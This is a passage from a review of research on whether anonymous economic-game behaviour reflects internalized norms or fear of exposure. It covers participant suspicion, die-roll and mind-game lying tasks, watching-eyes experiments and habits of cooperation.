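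These results make it less likely that demand alone explains a large difference between two conditions, but they assume that an open request is at least as powerful as a hint. If Orne was right that people shift away from what the researcher wants once they recognize it, a subtle cue could move them further than an open request, and the true value could lie outside the bounds. The method also deals only with guesses about what the researchers want, because a participant who suspects a hidden camera or doubts that the recipient exists would have the same doubt in either group.

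### Whether past deception makes people suspicious

One of Orne's participants remarked that "Psychologists always lie!" and Orne conceded that there was some truth in this. Experimental economists ban deception, partly because many consider it unethical. *What is considered deception in experimental economics* explains that they also worry that people who have been through a deceptive experiment may not believe the next researcher and may then behave erratically. On this view, participants' trust is a shared resource, and a psychologist who invents a recipient for convenience may leave other researchers at the university with participants who doubt their instructions.

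Alberti and Güth (2012), in *Studying deception without deceiving participants*, summarize a 2002 review by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the economist Andreas Ortmann, who concluded that deception makes people suspicious and that suspicion probably changes behavior. The evidence was stronger for people who had experienced deception than for those who only knew it was possible. Calder (1970), in *Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject*, also found that experiencing deception and knowing about it have different effects. In one of Calder's experiments, however, people's history as participants changed their attitude to experiments but not how they performed.

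Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested the economists' argument by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and then studying their behavior in later experiments. According to Alberti and Güth, the deception concerned the identity of other players. Deceived women were less likely to return, and the deception also affected how participants who did return behaved. This effect on behavior is hard to interpret because the deception also affected who returned. If the most trusting or the most easily offended people stay away, the average changes even if nobody who returns has changed their mind.

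In a laboratory experiment, Alberti and Güth gave one student the role of experimenter, another the role of dictator and a third the role of recipient. In 51 groups, the student experimenter could secretly exclude the recipient and profit from it, and 46 did so. The dictators then learned that exclusion had been possible and played again in the same session, now assured that the recipient would take part. Their gifts did not change significantly, nor did they differ significantly from those in 50 groups where exclusion had never been possible.

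The deception was close to what a suspicious dictator fears, since most of these dictators had been dividing money with someone who was no longer in the game. But another student was responsible for it, and the real experimenters had just disclosed it, so a dictator could reasonably have kept trusting the laboratory. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who learn that the researchers themselves have lied to them.

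A later study, described in the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested whether suspicion affected behavior across several tasks and samples. It found no overall effect, and in its analysis the absence of an effect was more than 30 times as likely as an effect. A few individual comparisons were significant, about as many as expected by chance.

This is reassuring for researchers who mainly want accurate averages, but less so for those studying internalization, because doubts about secrecy and doubts about the recipient have opposite effects on behavior. If past deception makes some people fear a hidden record and others think the recipient is fictional, the average may stay the same while individual behavior becomes weaker evidence of conscience. Comparing suspicious people with trusting ones also requires a way to tell them apart, and researchers usually ask participants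 whether they were suspicious.

### Asking people what they suspected

Orne noted that neither the experimenter nor the participant has much reason to want a truthful answer about whether the participant saw through the study. If the participant admits it, the experimenter loses the data and the participant loses the satisfaction of having helped. Orne called the result a "pact of ignorance". The experimenter asks something like "You didn't realize the others were actors, did you?", the participant says no, and neither pursues it further. In a survey of 77 social psychologists who had used deception, 57% said the experimenter asks these questions in person, and 58% said they discard the data of anyone who shows full awareness of the deception or purpose.

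Researchers can check whether participants answer these questions truthfully by giving them something to confess. Before the study starts, a confederate (an accomplice of the researchers who poses as another student) tells the participant about it. The experimenter later asks whether the participant had heard anything about the study. In Nichols and Maner's (2008) *The good-subject effect*, an experiment with 100 people, the confederate revealed a supposed hypothesis. Participants tended to behave in ways that confirmed it, especially if they had certain attitudes toward the experiment or experimenter, but none admitted having heard it. In experiments by other researchers, 1 of 81 participants admitted having received the answer to a task, and 1 of 16 admitted having received information beforehand. More participants confessed in Newberry (1973), but between 30% and 80% still lied, depending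 on the conditions.

A larger experiment used 624 psychology students. A confederate told half of them that their upcoming feedback would be false and was meant to manipulate their mood. Raters then scored how fully each student admitted to having prior information, from 1 (no admission) to 5 (complete admission). Informed students averaged 1.21, compared with 1.10 for students who had heard nothing. Even after the experimenters revealed the deception, the informed students averaged only 1.62.

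The same researchers then improved the questions, gave students at least five minutes alone at a computer to answer them, and stressed the importance of honesty for science. Of 69 informed students, 36 now showed that they knew about the deception or the study's purpose, but the rest still did not reveal it, and few said that anyone had told them. Offering extra course credit for naming the true purpose made students more willing to reveal what they knew but less willing to admit that someone had told them. When 456 other students considered similar situations, 44% said they would worry about ruining the study, 39% about losing credit or payment and 35% about getting someone else into trouble.

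The last of these worries suggests that the lowest admission rates understate how often people would admit ordinary suspicions, since someone who works out alone that the recipient is fictional has no informant to protect. Some of the informed students may also have ignored the confederate or not believed the story, so not all of those who stayed silent were lying. The 36 of 69 is probably a better guide than the 1 of 81, though it comes from a more careful procedure than most.

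Dropping participants who admit suspicion helps only a little. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants suspect a hidden record and 36 of them behave well, while 30 of the 60 who believe they are unobserved do so. The researcher wants the rate for the second group, which is 50%, but sees the overall rate of 66%. If the researcher's questions identify half of the suspicious participants and they are dropped, 48 of the remaining 80 have behaved well, or 60%. If the questions identify 1 in 81, the figure stays at about 66%.

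People may also report suspicions they did not have at the time. Orne noted that participants can work out the hypothesis afterward from their own behavior. A dictator game player who kept all the money has a reason to decide that the recipient never seemed real, so a link between doubt and selfishness does not show that the doubt came first.

Questions about secrecy are also unreliable because participants must answer them to the same researchers whose promise is in doubt. Participants who trusted the promise can safely say so, but those who behaved well because they suspected a hidden record have reason to think that their answers will be traceable too. Admitting the suspicion would also suggest that their good behavior was not sincere. The answers are therefore least reliable from the participants researchers most need to identify, and asking whether they answered honestly has the same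 problem. The anonymity ratings that Kogler and colleagues collected may also be unreliable, since students who had gone through elaborate privacy measures could tell that the researchers hoped for high ratings and may have given higher ones for that reason.

In one of Orne's partial remedies, an interviewer who does not know how the participant behaved starts with broad questions and presses anyone who says "I don't know". Another is to describe the whole procedure to people who never take part and ask what they would have made of it. These people have no conduct to defend, but they can only guess what they would have believed with real money in front of them. Laney and colleagues planted a decoy purpose in a study of false memories, then later told participants they had been deceived and asked what the real purpose was. This removes much of the reason for participants to pretend they suspected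 nothing, but it requires the kind of deception that economists want to avoid.

The randomized-response technique could also help if a researcher paired the birthday statement with "I suspected that someone could find out what I chose". A suspicious participant could then answer truthfully without revealing their suspicion. The researcher would learn roughly how many participants had been suspicious, but could not identify them and exclude their data. Participants who wanted the study to succeed could still deny their suspicions, since they would know that each denial lowers the estimated number of suspicious participants.

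## Cheating tasks in which no single lie can be proved

Asking participants whether they trusted a promise of secrecy only works if they trust the person asking. Researchers can avoid the question by using a task in which nobody can prove that a particular person lied. Each participant learns something in private, such as the result of a die roll, and reports it for money. The researcher sees only the reports and uses the known odds to estimate how many people in the group lied. The birthday question also uses chance to protect individuals while still allowing an estimate for the group.

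### A private roll of the die

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced the best-known version in *Lies in Disguise* (2008; journal publication 2013). Between 2004 and 2007, they added a task lasting less than ten minutes to the end of other experiments in Zurich. Each student rolled a die and entered the result on a computer. A reported roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, each worth about $0.80 at the time, and a 6 paid nothing.

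The experimenters stayed out of the room. They told students to roll at least once more after the first throw to check that the die was fair, but only the first throw counted for payment. The extra rolls also meant that nobody could tell from the number left showing whether a student had lied about the first throw.

Among 389 students who were taking part for the first time, 35.0% reported a 5, about twice the 16.7% that chance predicts. Suppose that everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, and let m be the share of the other students who falsely claimed one. The share of reports that are 5s, s, is then

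s = 1/6 + m × 5/6

and solving for m gives

m = (s − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

Since 35% of the students claimed a 5 (s = 0.35), m is 0.22, meaning that about 22% of those who did not roll a 5 claimed one. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is roughly 16% to 28%. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi treat 22% as an upper bound on the share of pure income maximizers, who would claim a 5 whatever they rolled. The true share may be lower, because some students might report a 4 as a 5 but not a 6 as a 5.

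The share of students who reported a 6 can be used to estimate how many were honest. A 6 paid nothing, so nobody had a financial reason to claim one falsely, and the 6.4% who reported one were presumably telling the truth. Honest people would report a 6 one time in six, so about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the students were honest whatever they rolled. That leaves about 40% who were neither always honest nor always out for the maximum.

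Many students (27.2%) reported a 4. Together, 4s and 5s exceeded their expected share by 29 percentage points, so at least about 29% of the students lied. The true figure could be higher, because reporting a 4 as a 5, or a 6 as a 3, doesn't change the combined share of 4s and 5s.

These calculations need a fairly large group. Even if 100 people were all honest, there would be about a 4% chance that 24 or more of them rolled the best-paying number. The method also can't identify the honest individuals, so a researcher can't check whether they were the ones who feared a hidden camera.

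### Fear of exposure in the die roll

Lying about a private die roll is hard to prove, but a suspicious student might still imagine a camera in the ceiling or a die that transmits its result. Some later researchers had participants roll the die under a cup to make the privacy more convincing.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi acknowledge that some students in the Zurich experiments may have worried about detection despite the precautions. Some evidence that such worries keep people honest comes from 111 students who happened to take part twice. The share reporting a 4 or a 5 rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second, and the estimated upper limit on the share who would always claim a 5 rose from about 18% to 42%. By the second time, these students had reason to believe that lying had no consequences.

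Students who had done the task before may also have come to think that everyone lies. When the experimenters paid students to guess what others had reported, 41 newcomers expected, on average, that 28% of reports would be 5s, while 19 experienced students expected 48%. Or getting away with a small lie may have made the next one easier.

The students who still reported low earnings the second time are better evidence of internalization. The first-session reports of the 25 students who claimed between 0 and 3 francs the second time were close to the even spread that honest rolls produce. Allowing for honest students who rolled a 4 or a 5, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that at least 35% of the returning students were honest regardless of what they rolled.

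The "mind game" removes the remaining chance of proof. Participants secretly think of a number from 1 to 6, then roll a die and receive money if they report that it matched their number. Filming or rigging the die would not expose a liar, because only the participant knows the chosen number. If the die is fair, honest people get a match one time in six on average, even if most of them think of the same number.

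*Incentives and Cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) compared the mind game with an ordinary private die roll and varied the reward. People lied more in the mind game, and raising the reward increased lying there but not in the die roll. This is the most direct evidence that a remaining fear of exposure can look like honesty, because many people who seemed honest in the die roll were apparently willing to lie for enough money once nobody could expose them.

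The earlier inequality shows how this could happen. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden camera, and being exposed would be twelve times as bad for the student as losing the money gained by lying. The expected loss is then 1.2 times the gain, however large the gain is, so the student never lies about the die roll. Suppose also that lying itself bothers the student as much as losing $3 would (c = $3). In the mind game, where p is zero, the student tells the truth when a lie would gain $1 but lies when it would gain $5. A researcher who ran only the die roll might conclude that the student would not lie for any amount.

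This explanation works only if exposure feels worse as the stakes rise. Otherwise, a large enough reward would outweigh the fear of exposure, and lying in the die roll would increase too.

The mind game may also make lying feel less bad. Someone who thought of a 2 may half believe a moment later that it was a 4, whereas someone who rolled a 2 remembers seeing it. That uncertainty would lower c as well as p. The extra lying in the mind game therefore reflects both feeling safer and finding it easier to excuse oneself.

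Parra (2024), in *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments*, compared two tasks. In the observable task, the random draw appeared on the participant's screen, so the researcher could know the true result. In the mind game, participants chose a color in their minds and then drew one from ten boxes marked with question marks. Observability had such a strong effect that Parra expects observable tasks to hide the effects of other changes. If fear of exposure already keeps most people honest, raising the reward or changing the instructions will make little difference.

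This affects how to interpret the often-repeated finding that higher payments do not significantly change what people report. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found no significant change when they tripled the payments in one version of their task. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports the same for a die roll with a broader online sample in the United Kingdom, which suggests that the result is not limited to students. Kajackaite and Gneezy also found this pattern in their die roll, but in their mind game reports did change with the payment. This weakens the case for treating the finding as evidence of a strong norm, under which people who won't lie for a small sum won't lie for a larger one either.

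In April 2026, Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, a plan for another test of stakes with 1,250 people recruited online. Four groups of 250 would play for $1 or $10, in real or hypothetical money. A fifth group would play for no money and hear only that reporting the winning number counts as a win. The planned sample gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points between two groups.

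The plan includes recording whether participants click the link to the die and whether they leave the survey tab, so an online participant who suspects the software is tracking them may be right. Someone who claims a 5 without opening the link may have rolled their own die, so the record is suspicious but doesn't prove a lie.

### Looking dishonest without being caught

Nobody who saw only the report can prove that a student who claimed 5 francs lied, but the claim is still suspicious. If 35% of students claim 5 francs and only 16.7% rolled a 5, fewer than half of those claims are true. A student who wants the experimenter to think well of them therefore has a reason to avoid the top report, even if they are sure nobody saw the die.

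An observer who knew the Zurich group's results would put the chance that a given student was always honest at 39% before seeing that student's report. The table shows how each report should change that estimate, assuming everyone who claimed nothing was honest.

| Francs claimed | Share of students | Chance that the student was always honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 89% |
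| 2 | 11.6% | 56% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 51% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 24% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 18% |

The loss of reputation differs from the loss from being caught, L, because it does not depend on proof. It also affects people who tell the truth, since a student who really rolled a 5 looks just as suspicious as one who made it up. If d stands for this loss, a researcher who sees someone pass up a gain can infer only that

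c ≥ g − p × L − a − d

An observer who knew the true figures would trust a student who claimed 4 francs hardly more than one who claimed 5. But the newcomers who guessed at others' reports expected only 17% of them to be 4s, about the rate for honest rolls. By their average guesses, 56% of students were always honest. The chance that a particular student was one of them would stay at 56% if the student reported a 4 but fall to 33% if the student reported a 5. Someone with these beliefs would therefore expect to gain money by falsely claiming 4 francs without seeming less honest.

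This could explain why so many students reported 4s. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi show that a simple dislike of lying for larger gains could not explain it. Suppose some people are willing to add up to 2 francs to their true earnings. Those who rolled a 2 will report a 4, and those who rolled a 4 will report a 5. These lies offset each other, so 4s should make up no more than one-sixth of this group's reports.

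In a theoretical paper also called *Lies in Disguise*, Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016) assume that people dislike being seen as cheats. The audience in their model cannot see the die and judges people by what they report. How bad a report looks depends on how many liars the audience expects to choose the same number, so each person's best lie depends on what other people do.

Another explanation for the 4s does not involve an observer. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also let 34 students choose a payment between 0 and 5 francs without rolling a die. Five of them took less than 5 francs, although taking all 5 required no lie, and four of those five took 4. Some restraint in the die roll may therefore reflect modesty about money rather than honesty.

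The extra throws are another possible explanation. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi allowed them to make lying easier, because they thought students might be more willing to report a number they had actually rolled than to invent one. *Dishonesty and justifications* (Clist and Hong, 2025) examines the role of this second, unpaid roll. If everyone rolled twice and reported the better result, 25% would claim 4 francs and 31% would claim 5, close to the actual figures of 27% and 35%. These people would be breaking the rules, but they would not be choosing a 4 to look honest.

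Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran an extra-anonymous version to test whether the experimenter's opinion mattered. Each student took an envelope from a box, which made it less plausible that the envelopes were secretly marked. Each envelope held five 1-franc coins and an empty spare envelope. After rolling the die, students kept the coins they claimed to have earned and sealed the rest in the spare envelope. The comparison group left the spare envelopes on their desks, where the experimenter could match them to students. The extra-anonymous group dropped theirs into a box by the door, so nobody could tell who had claimed what.

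The extra anonymity made little difference. In the extra-anonymous group, 33% of 137 students took all 5 francs and 24% took 4 francs, compared with 29% of 140 students for each amount in the other group. Neither these shares nor the overall distribution differed significantly. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi conclude that students cared little what the experimenter thought of them personally, though students may still have cared what the experimenter would think of the group. They suggest that many wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves.

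However, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the share of students taking 5 francs changed by about 15 percentage points. That is more than the gap between the comparison group's 29% and the 17% that honest rolls would produce, so the test could have missed a considerable effect of reputation. The extra anonymity also did not address fear of being caught, since a student who suspected a camera would have suspected it in both groups.

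*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) varied whether the experimenter could check participants' reports. Participants drew a number at random and were paid based only on the number they reported. In one condition, the experimenter could check the number they had drawn, and in the other only the participant saw it. Most lies claimed the highest number, but some participants reported a number between the one they drew and the highest, and more did so when the experimenter could not check.

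The wish to look honest explains this difference well. A smaller lie is more believable, and so protects a person's reputation, only when nobody can check it. When the draw is on record, anyone prepared to lie might as well claim the maximum. If participants had cared only about seeing themselves as honest, it should have mattered less whether the experimenter could see the true number, since they knew what they had drawn in both conditions.

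Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel also found more partial lying when the highest number was less likely to come up. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 falsely claim the highest number. If the true chance of drawing it is one in ten, about ten others really drew it, so about half the claims are true. If the chance is one in a hundred, only about one other person drew it, so about ten in eleven claims are false. Someone who dislikes only the act of lying has no reason to respond to these odds, but someone who wants to be believed will choose a more plausible number.

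### What the pooled experiments support

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. It placed each result on a scale where 0 is the average payment if everyone is honest and 1 is the payment if everyone claims the maximum. The average was about 0.23, so people took about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. The students in the main Zurich group earned about 3.52 francs on average, compared with 2.50 for honest rolls and a maximum of 5, or about 0.41 on this scale.

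An average of a quarter could mean that a quarter of the participants claimed the maximum and the rest told the truth, or that most participants exaggerated a little. Fear of exposure may also have lowered the average, so it may understate how much people would lie if they were sure that nobody could check.

Abeler and colleagues then worked out how people would report under many possible motives and ran new experiments to compare those motives. They varied the chance of drawing a high number and whether the researchers could see the draw. Both changes affected reports, which is hard to explain if people care only about the act of lying. Changing what participants believed others had reported made little difference. This counts against the idea that people decide how much to lie by copying others, and it makes copying a somewhat less likely explanation for the returning Zurich students.

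A wish to look honest cannot by itself explain why people report their true rolls. Someone who cares only about money and appearances would rank the possible reports the same way whatever the die showed, so they would have no reason to report a number just because they rolled it. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people tell the truth mainly because they prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest.

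If they are right, some of the restraint in these experiments comes from c and would remain without an audience, and some comes from d and depends on someone seeing the report. The mind game removes the possibility of proof, but the experimenter still knows who claimed a match. Sealed envelopes hide who made each claim, but a participant may still suspect a camera over the die. A researcher could remove both concerns by having people play the mind game and pay themselves from an unmarked envelope. If participants understood and believed the procedure, any remaining honesty would have to come from their own standards or from an audience they imagined.

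## Pictures of eyes and habits formed under observation

A participant in the mind game could pay themselves from an unmarked envelope, be certain that nobody will ever know, and still behave as they would around other people. Fehr and Schneider (2007) summarize the view of some evolutionary psychologists that signs of other people, such as nearby voices, make us guard our reputations even when nothing is at stake. A related view is that people learn to behave well in front of others and continue out of habit when nobody can see them. On either view, a more convincing promise of secrecy wouldn't solve the experimenter's problem, because something other than the belief that they might be found out is restraining the participants.

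If h stands for restraint that does not depend on what a person believes, then a researcher who has brought p, a and d to zero can conclude only that

c + h ≥ g

A large h would make people look as if they had internalized a norm when they had only failed to adjust to being alone.

### The first experiments with eyes

In Haley and Fessler's *Nobody's watching?* (2005), 124 people played anonymous dictator games. Some used a computer displaying two stylized eyes, and some wore earmuffs that muffled the sounds of other people. Almost twice as many people gave money when the screen showed eyes. The earmuffs seemed to reduce giving, but not significantly. Participants presumably knew that a picture on a screen can't see, so Haley and Fessler suggested that such cues affect intuitive judgments without changing explicit knowledge of the rules.

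Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, tested the idea in a university coffee room, where 48 members of a psychology division paid for drinks through an honesty box. For ten weeks, the banner above the price list alternated between pictures of eyes and pictures of flowers. The researchers used milk consumption to estimate how many drinks people had made. People paid about £0.42 per liter of milk in the weeks with eyes and £0.15 in the weeks with flowers, a 2.76-fold difference (p = 0.011).

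The money in the box was counted only as weekly totals, so a few people who paid more often when the eyes were displayed could have produced the whole difference. A coffee cost 50 pence and a liter of milk is enough for dozens of cups, so most drinks apparently went unpaid for even in the weeks with eyes. A colleague could also have walked in at any moment. Bateson and colleagues thought that anyone who didn't pay was unlikely to be seen, but the eyes may have reminded people of this small, real risk.

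They nevertheless concluded that subtle cues in a laboratory might "override the explicit instructions of the experimenter" about anonymity, and that concern for reputation might then explain much of the generosity in anonymous experiments. A later review, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, attributed the effect of pictures of eyes to "unconscious hard-wired reactions".

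### Larger samples and a failed replication

In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) put posters of eyes around a laboratory and had 118 students divide £5 in private. Of those who saw eyes, 80% gave something, compared with 63% of those who saw a university logo. The average gift did not rise, partly because fewer people in the eyes group gave away more than half (9% compared with 22%). The two groups felt about equally anonymous, so behavior changed without a change in belief, as the automatic account predicts.

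Nettle and colleagues pooled seven studies with 887 people and also found that pictures of eyes made people more likely to give something but did not reliably change the average gift. The pictures multiplied the odds of giving by 1.39, which would raise the share of givers from 60% to about 68%.

The effect on the share of givers was not significant in a larger set of experiments. Stefanie Northover and three colleagues pooled 26 experiments on the amount given, with 2,732 participants, and 27 on the share who gave, with 19,512. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Northover reports no significant effect on either measure. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, gives the effect sizes as 0.03 and 0.13.

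These averages could hide an effect that appears only under certain conditions, but researchers have proposed conflicting conditions. Northover lists studies in which images of eyes affected only men, only people who saw them briefly, or only people with few others around. Bateson, Callow and colleagues (2013), in *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social*, attached leaflets to parked bicycles and recorded what 620 returning cyclists did with them. Signs with eyes made no overall difference to littering and, contrary to the studies that found an effect only with few others around, seemed to reduce it only when at least six other people were nearby.

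Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, argued that pictures of eyes should deter bad behavior more reliably than they encourage generosity, because bad behavior affects a reputation more consistently. They pooled 15 experiments and reported that eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behavior by 35%. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.65, so it overstates the reduction in risk. If 30% of people would litter without the eyes, about 22% would litter with them, a 27% reduction in risk.

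The results varied widely, and some of the signs contained more than eyes. One campaign against bicycle theft added a police logo and the words "Cycle Thieves We're Watching You", which could make a thief believe that someone really was watching. Four of the experiments measured dishonesty, the behavior closest to the die-roll tasks. According to the counts Dear and colleagues list, 68 of 255 people were dishonest in front of eyes and 71 of 237 without them. The rate was about 3 percentage points lower with eyes, with a 95% interval from 11 points lower to 5 points higher, so these experiments show no clear effect.

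In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered test, publishing their predictions and analysis plan in advance. In their dictator game, 355 Canadian students each divided $10. One group decided anonymously, another did so with a picture of eyes on the screen, and the third knew that a whiteboard would show everyone's decision beside a participant number. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave.

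The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that someone was watching the amount they allocated. The average was 2.7 in the anonymous group, 2.4 in the group that saw eyes and 3.6 in the public group. The eyes therefore did not make people feel more watched, at least by the time they answered. The anonymous group's average was well above the minimum of 1, although the experimenters had truthfully told that group that nobody would know what they chose.

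This study can't show much about the effect of pictures of eyes, because real publicity didn't increase giving either. More than half of the students gave $5, leaving little room for an increase.

In the blog post *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) made a broader objection to the laboratory failures, arguing that people who know they are in an experiment already feel watched by the experimenter, so pictures of eyes add little. The people in the coffee-room study did not know they were in an experiment, had few real observers around, and seldom behaved generously to begin with. Nettle knew of no failed replication under those conditions and pointed to positive results from other settings, including charitable donations in a Japanese tavern.

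Rotella and colleagues count Brudermann and colleagues' field study of honesty boxes for newspapers, a setting much like the coffee room, as a failed replication. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers*, also found no effect in the field. They question the positive laboratory results as well, because participants who see eyes on a screen may infer that the experimenters expect them to behave well. If so, the participants are responding deliberately to a demand characteristic, and their generosity is not evidence of an automatic reaction.

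### Observers who can really see

Real observers have a clearer effect than pictures. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 effects from studies with 788,164 participants. The average correlation between being observable and behaving generously or helpfully was 0.14. If two groups of equal size had gifts that varied as much as those at Penn State, the observable group would give an average of about $0.46 more out of $10. The table shows the same conversion for different kinds of observer.

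| Who could observe | Effects | Average correlation (95% interval) | Equivalent rise in a $10 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but something suggested an observer | 49 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | $0.32 |
| The experimenter only | 12 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | $0.66 |
| Other participants | 45 | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) | $0.50 |
| Onlookers with no other role | 12 | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.48) | $1.21 |

Onlookers were the only type of observer that had a significantly larger effect than a suggestion of being watched. In one study, they stood directly behind participants. But when Bradley and colleagues analyzed the important differences between studies together, the size of the effect depended only on whether people made repeated decisions, and no longer on the type of observer. The onlookers' large effect may therefore partly reflect other features of those studies.

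The figure of 0.10 for suggested observers seems to conflict with Northover's null results. Bradley and colleagues explain that they included studies Northover left out, along with other ways of suggesting an audience, such as having people complete sentences about being in public. These sentences can make someone picture an audience, and the resulting change in behavior would then belong in a, not h.

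The correlations also vary widely around these averages. Given the spread that Bradley and colleagues estimate, the true correlation in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5.

A study that compares a picture with a person changes many things at once, including who is in the room. Cañigueral and Hamilton (2019), in *Being watched*, changed little except whether participants believed they were being watched. Participants answered questions from a woman on a screen, supposedly a charity volunteer. In one half of the session, they believed that she was on a live video call and could see their answers. The call was actually a recording, and the experimenter held a rehearsed conversation with it to make it seem live. In the other half, the connection appeared to fail, and participants knowingly used recorded clips of a second volunteer. The researchers varied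 which woman appeared in which half.

The participants responded to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give money to a homeless person, and to offers to donate part of a bonus of up to £4. Their answers to the dilemmas averaged 58% of the way toward the more helpful option when they thought the woman could see them and 53% when they knew she couldn't (p = 0.05). They accepted 15.1 of 24 donation offers when they thought she could see them and 14.3 when they knew she couldn't (p = 0.07). People with more traits of social anxiety changed their answers to the dilemmas more between the two conditions.

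These differences are small and statistically borderline, and they come from only 32 of the 43 people recruited. The researchers excluded nine who did not believe that the call was live and two who had poor eye-tracking data. Excluding the disbelievers makes sense when testing the effect of belief, though the researchers had to rely on what participants admitted afterward. If the differences are real, participants were responding to what they believed, since the recordings were the same. The study had no condition without a face, so it can't show whether a face that people know is recorded also makes them more generous.

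### Encounters that might not be one-off

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) addresses why people would protect a reputation in front of a stranger they will never meet again. The explanation starts from two possible mistakes. Someone who mistakes a one-off meeting for the start of a relationship wastes one favor, but the opposite mistake may lose them years of returned favors.

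Suppose a favor costs $1, and a relationship that begins with one will bring a net gain of $10. If q is the chance of meeting again, doing the favor pays on average when

q × 10 > (1 − q) × 1

This is true whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%, so a person who is 90% sure the meeting is one-off should still do the favor.

Delton and colleagues tested this reasoning in a computer simulation. Simulated agents met in pairs, some once and some repeatedly, and each received an imperfect clue about which kind of meeting it was. Each agent judged which kind was more likely, then cooperated with an inherited probability that depended on that judgment. Agents who earned more left more offspring. After many generations, agents often cooperated even when they had correctly judged a meeting to be one-off. In a second version, agents always acted on their judgments but inherited different standards of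 evidence. They evolved to require strong evidence before treating a meeting as one-off.

*One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile* (Zimmermann and Efferson, 2017) showed that an unbiased, rational agent would choose the same cooperation that evolves in models of one-shot reciprocity. The paper disputed the inference that people have a built-in bias to treat a stranger as someone they may meet again, whatever the experimenter tells them. An agent who puts the chance of a one-off meeting at 90% may still cooperate because of the 10% chance of meeting again, without misjudging the odds.

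An experimenter needs to know which account is right. If people are generous because they rationally allow for doubt, their generosity belongs in p × L, as does the honesty of the student who acts on a 7% suspicion. Better evidence of secrecy should then make them less generous. Only a bias that remains after the doubt has gone belongs in h, and a simulation can't show whether people have such a bias.

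### Habits carried into the laboratory

People spend most of their lives where others can reward or punish them, and they may carry the habits they form there into the laboratory. Such habits don't require an evolved reaction to eyes or strangers. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to create such a habit in one session.

Participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. One group's games tended to last long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because a partner could retaliate in later rounds, while the other group's usually ended too soon for that. Everyone then played anonymous single-round games, including a dictator game. People who had played the longer games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. The difference was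 largest among those who tended to rely on intuition.

Incentives in the first part of the session had therefore changed behavior in the second, where they no longer applied. Habit is one explanation. Another is that people who have just met a series of cooperative partners think better of the others in the session and want to treat them well. That motive is closer to gratitude than to habit, and it could also affect how much a dictator gives.

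Cañigueral and Hamilton found a faint sign of something similar. People who began with the supposedly live call accepted about as many donation offers afterward, when they knew the woman was a recording. People who began with the recordings accepted fewer offers while using them. Having just behaved well in front of someone may have led people to continue, but the effect of order was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

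If cooperation is a habit, people should cooperate more when they have no time to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported that people contributed more to a group project when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. In the original data, the hurried group contributed 8.6 percentage points more than the group that waited. When Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) replicated the experiment in 21 laboratories, the hurried group contributed 0.4 points less across all participants.

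About two-thirds of the hurried participants missed the deadline. When the researchers counted only people who had followed the timing instructions, the hurried group contributed about 10 points more. But if confused or reluctant people take longer, excluding slow participants will make the hurried group look more cooperative even when time pressure has no effect. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results fit this selection effect and no real effect of time pressure.

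The failed replication removes a main piece of evidence that cooperation is the quick, unreflective choice. It doesn't directly contradict *Habits of Virtue*, which did not depend on hurrying people. A habit may also guide someone who has plenty of time but sees no reason to reconsider.

### Separating automatic restraint from an internalized norm

An automatic response to observers and an internalized norm can produce the same behavior when a person is alone. To tell them apart, researchers need situations where the two would produce different behavior.

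Researchers could vary the signs of other people while checking that participants' beliefs about detection stay the same. Someone following their own norm has little reason to be more honest in front of a poster of eyes, unless the poster reminds them of the norm. Nettle and colleagues came close to this test, since their posters affected whether people gave but not how anonymous they felt. The larger collections of studies make that result doubtful. They also make it less likely that stray cues explain much of the generosity in laboratories, but they provide little evidence about habits that need no cue.

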